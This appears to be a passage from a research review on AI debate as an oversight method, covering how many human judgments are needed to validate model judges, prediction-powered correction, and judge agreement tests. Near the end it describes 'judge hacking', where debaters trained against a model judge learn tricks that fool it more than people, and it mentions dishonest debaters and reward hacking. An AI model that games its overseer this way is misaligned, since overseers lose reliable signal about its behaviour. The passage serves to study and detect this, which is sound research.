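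All four judges respond to the debate in the same way, but only the first two become more accurate. When the text is hidden, people and models both start near the first row, so their gains should be similar. In the discoveries study, many people were probably near the first or second row, while the models were mostly in the last two rows.

Gemini 3 Flash fits this explanation. When it had a false belief, its accuracy hardly changed after the debate, but its average confidence fell from 95.8 to 87.4, as if the debate had weakened the belief without overturning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less confident, and it changed its verdict more often.

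The explanation does not work for GPT-5.2, because evidence that favours the truth should not make a judge less accurate. The debate setup may have contributed to the drop in accuracy, since each debater had to argue from the general belief that matched its side. In the debate about supersonic flight, the dishonest debater argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. This is a good argument to a judge instructed to believe that reliable supersonic aircraft don't exist, and the honest debater's references to Concorde contradict that belief.

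In the COVID-19 study, mainstream and sceptical participants both gained about seven points, which shows that prior beliefs do not always prevent people from learning from a debate. But the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general views did not strongly determine their answers about particular claims, and many sceptics had no false answer to correct.

A fairer comparison would create the belief in the same way for both kinds of judge. An experimenter could hide a story from the judges, as Khan and colleagues did, and first show them all the same misleading summary of it. People and models would then have the same reason to believe the wrong answer, without the experimenter telling the models to keep believing it. The experimenter could also vary how convincing the summary was to match the judges' confidence before the debate. If people still changed their minds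 more readily than the models, it would be hard to attribute the difference to prior knowledge or role-playing.

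## How many human judgments does it take to validate a model judge?

A paired study needs enough people to measure human accuracy under every protocol, and the experimenter must recruit again for each new protocol. In a cheaper design, a model judges every debate and people judge a random sample of them. The experimenter then uses the human judgments to decide whether she can trust the model's results, or to correct them.

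### Agreement can hide a wrong ranking

The simplest check is to count how often the model and people give the same verdict. But a model can agree with people in most cases and still rank two protocols in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

| Out of 100 cases | Both right | Only people right | Only model right | Both wrong | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
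| Debate | 63 | 7 | 3 | 27 | 70% | 66% |
| Consultancy | 62 | 2 | 8 | 28 | 64% | 70% |

The model agrees with people in 90% of cases under both protocols. Yet people are six points more accurate with debate, while the model is four points more accurate with consultancy. With 10% disagreement under each protocol, the model's estimate of the difference in accuracy between protocols can be off by up to 20 points.

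A model judge that was five points more accurate than human judges under both protocols would still give the right difference between the protocols. Validation therefore needs to check the model's estimate of that difference, which requires human verdicts under each protocol. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the model's errors differed between protocols, and it overstated debate's advantage.

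### How many judgments show a difference?

If people are right 60% of the time without help and 70% after a debate, an experimenter may want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (a power of 80%), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Each condition then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

independent judgments. Validating the model takes more, because it means comparing two gains, the human one and the model's, and the random errors of all four conditions add up. With similar accuracies, detecting a 10-point difference between the gains takes about 706 judgments in each of the four conditions. A five-point difference takes four times as many.

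Only half of these judgments have to come from people. Model verdicts are cheap, and with 10,000 of them per condition, about 366 human judgments per condition are enough. Having people and the model judge the same debates also helps, because an unusually easy or hard sample then affects both. If people and the model agree on 80% of the debates, the experimenter needs a little over 300 human judgments per condition, and at 90% agreement about half as many.

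### Many verdicts from a few people

These calculations assume that every judgment is independent. Verdicts from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are more careful or more trusting than others. If each person gives *m* verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* verdicts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty people who judge 20 debates each produce 400 verdicts, but with a correlation of 0.1 these are worth about 138.

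The same formula applies when many people judge the same debate or question. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, a hypothetical figure, they would estimate overall accuracy about as precisely as 196 independent verdicts. The loss is smaller when comparing two protocols on the same questions, because a hard question lowers accuracy under both.

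In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each participant judged a single debate. This removes the correlation between verdicts from the same person and prevents one debate from affecting how someone judges the next. But every verdict requires a new recruit, who must first learn the task.

### No significant difference does not mean a match

An experimenter with 100 judgments in each of the four conditions might find that the human gain is two points larger than the model's, with a 95% interval from about −17 to +21 points. The difference would not be significant, but the model could still be missing most of a large human gain or greatly exaggerating a small one, and the experiment would probably not detect either error.

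To show that the gains match, she has to decide in advance how large a difference she would tolerate, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The usual method tests separately that the difference is not too far above zero and not too far below it. If the true gains are identical and she tolerates a difference of 10 points, she needs about 771 judgments in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of showing this. If she tolerates only five points, she needs about 3,083 per condition.

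Few debate experiments could collect enough human judgments to meet the stricter standard. A looser standard may still be enough for choosing which protocols to test in a human study, as long as the effects of interest are larger than the error it allows.

### Using people to correct the model

The experimenter doesn't have to show that the model matches people if she can measure its error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average such as accuracy, the estimate is

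$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - F_j)$$

The first term is the model's average result over *N* debates that people have not judged. The second is the average of the human result *Y* minus the model's result *F* over the *n* debates that both have judged. Each result is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is right on 74% of the *N* debates, and on the *n* debates people are right on 66% and the model on 72%, the estimate of human accuracy is 74 + (66 − 72) = 68%.

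This estimate is not systematically too high or too low, even if the model is a poor judge. A poor judge just makes it less precise. The variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-F)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{N}$$

If a study has 100 human and 10,000 model judgments, people and the model are each right 60% of the time, and they agree on 80% of the debates, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.2/100 + 0.24/10,000 = 0.002024. An estimate from *n* human judgments alone has a variance of 0.24/*n*, so matching that precision would take about 0.24/0.002024 ≈ 119 human judgments, only 19 more than the study used.

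*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improved the method by multiplying the model's results by a weight in both terms. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's results, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The experimenter estimates the best weight from the data, so the result is essentially never worse than using human judgments alone.

| Agreement, with 60% accuracy for both | What 100 human judgments are worth, unweighted | With the best weight |
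|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79 | 116 |
| 80% | 119 | 151 |
| 90% | 234 | 264 |
| 95% | 458 | 487 |

At 70% agreement, the unweighted method is worse than discarding the model's verdicts. Agreement in real debates may be about this low, since it was 67.9% in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues. With that study's accuracies, adding the model's verdicts to 100 human ones would be equivalent to having about 65 human verdicts without weighting and 106 with it, so people would still have to do nearly all the judging.

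### Correcting a comparison between protocols

An experimenter can apply the correction to each protocol separately and subtract the results. If the model is as accurate as people under both protocols and agrees with them on 80% of cases, detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes roughly 250 human judgments per protocol instead of 353.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied the equivalent problem in machine translation, where the aim is to tell which of two systems is better. They showed that when there are many more automatic scores than human ones, the share of human judgments saved is approximately

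$$\operatorname{Corr}(Y_1 - Y_2,\; F_1 - F_2)^2$$

where each difference compares the two systems on the same input. For debate research, the corresponding quantity is how well the model predicts which questions people answer better under one protocol than under the other. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the human judgments. On six translation datasets, running both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate ones, though in theory it can go either way.

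Because the formula squares the correlation, a model that tends to pick whichever system people like less can also save human work. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the saving as a measure of agreement. A judge that is useful in this method could still be a terrible substitute for a person when used alone.

The method also has two conditions that are easy to break. People must judge a random sample of the debates the estimate is about, and the experimenter must not have used their verdicts to train the model or to choose the prompt that agrees with them best. When human verdicts are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) divides them into parts and uses each part to correct the predictions of a model trained only on the others.

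### Thirty-two judges, about two votes

Adding model judges is much cheaper than adding people, but it helps little if the models make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items in each of three tasks that involve drawing inferences from short texts. Every item already had labels from 100 people.

The researchers counted an error whenever a model's label differed from the most common human label. The errors overlapped so much that the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. By the formula for repeated judgments, their average correlation is almost 0.5. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only slightly more than two independent votes.

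They also measured how closely the models' votes matched the spread of human opinion. By this measure, the panel did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item. The researchers estimated that 32 judges achieved at least 94% of what any number of similar judges could.

The choice of judges matters more than their number. On panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These tasks were not debates, so the exact figures may not apply to debates.

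### Can the model take one person's place?

A different kind of test compares the model with individual people instead of with the correct answers. For their alternative annotator test, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The experimenter leaves out one person at a time. On each item, she checks whether the model or the missing person agrees better with the remaining people, and a tie counts for both. The model beats that person if

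$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant amount. Each ρ is the share of items on which that judge did at least as well as the other, and ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work. If the model beats at least half of the people, it passes. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one type of prompt.

This test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out studies where each participant judges one debate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models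 and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each.

Both tests allow a model to agree with people better than people agree with each other. This is an advantage for labelling data, but it can make a model a misleading judge of protocols. Imagine that every debate convinces 80% of people of the truth and every consultancy convinces 75%. After debates, a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two people agree only 68% of the time. The model could easily pass both tests, but it would be right 100% of the time under both protocols and so would show no benefit from debate.

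Even so, interpreting a judge's agreement score requires a human score for comparison. Yang and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, their best judge scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920. On another, the best judge scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. Without the human scores, the first judge would look like the better substitute.

### Training a judge to predict people

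Researchers could train a model to judge like people instead of searching for one that already does. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that the company's safety team was looking into training model judges to be better proxies for human ones. Debate had helped less in the team's experiments than theory predicted. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good, so the team suspected that the models were bad at judging them. It planned to train debaters against the improved judges next and check whether debate then worked better. The proxies were meant to speed up research, and the team still expected to use human judges when aligning models in practice.

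No result has appeared so far. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the team's work on supervising stronger systems now goes into unpublished experiments with debate. They do not mention a judge trained to imitate people, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind researchers published the following month, did not use one.

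Anyone who trains such a judge should have it predict the share of people who would choose each answer, because a single verdict would be the same for an 80% majority as for a unanimous one. In the example above, a judge that predicted 80% for each debate and 75% for each consultancy would recover the five-point difference. The experimenter would need one set of human verdicts for training and another for validation, so a proxy takes more human work at the start than an ordinary model judge.

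### Which debates should people see?

It is tempting to show people only the debates where the model is unsure or where two models disagree, since errors are probably more common there. But the average error in those debates is not the average error overall. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 debates, and people judge 100 from each group. Where the models disagree, people are 20 points less accurate than the main model judge, and elsewhere they are two points less accurate. A plain average over the 200 debates gives a correction of −11 points. Weighting each group by its true size gives

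$$0.1 \times (-20) + 0.9 \times (-2) = -3.8$$

An experimenter can oversample difficult debates if she knows each debate's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. But she can't leave out the debates on which the models agree, because a trick that fools all of them will appear only in those debates. The sample should also include enough cases in which the dishonest side speaks first and in which a consultant defends the wrong answer, since model judges may be biased in these cases.

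With a fixed budget, one verdict on each of 300 debates usually gives a better estimate of accuracy than three verdicts on each of 100. But some debates need several human judges to measure how much people disagree with each other. The human judges should not see the model's verdict before giving their own, because the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues described could make the model seem to agree with people more than it does.

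### When old human judgments stop being enough

Training the debaters further can make a correction wrong even if the model judge hasn't changed. Suppose the model judge approves 70% of answers and people approve 68%, so the correction is −2 points. After more training, the model judge approves 90% and people approve 75%. The old correction gives 88%, which is 13 points too high. Judge hacking would produce this pattern if the debaters' tricks worked better on the model judge than on people.

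The experimenter therefore needs new human judgments at intervals during training, especially when the model's approval rate rises quickly. If people and the model agree on about 80% of debates and she knows the earlier difference between them precisely, 100 new judgments give her an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 13 points in that difference. Detecting a five-point shift with the same probability takes about 630 judgments.

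A new task also requires new human judgments. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, whether a model could replace a person depended mainly on the task, so a model judge validated on stories may fail on contract law.

Replacing the judge requires fewer new human judgments, because the experimenter can run the new model on debates people have already judged and compare the verdicts. A newer version may not agree more closely with people. None of the judges Yang and colleagues tested was best on all four of their datasets. If the experimenter tries many models on the same human verdicts and keeps the one that agrees best, some of its lead will be due to chance, so she should confirm the result on verdicts she didn't use to choose it.

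A researcher can notice that a judge has changed only if she knows exactly what she validated. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for documenting model judges. It covers the version, access date, settings and prompt, as well as plans for maintaining or retiring an ongoing evaluation. The software around the model needs to be documented too. In the debates between judges run by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded option A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. They had not logged how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the discussion.
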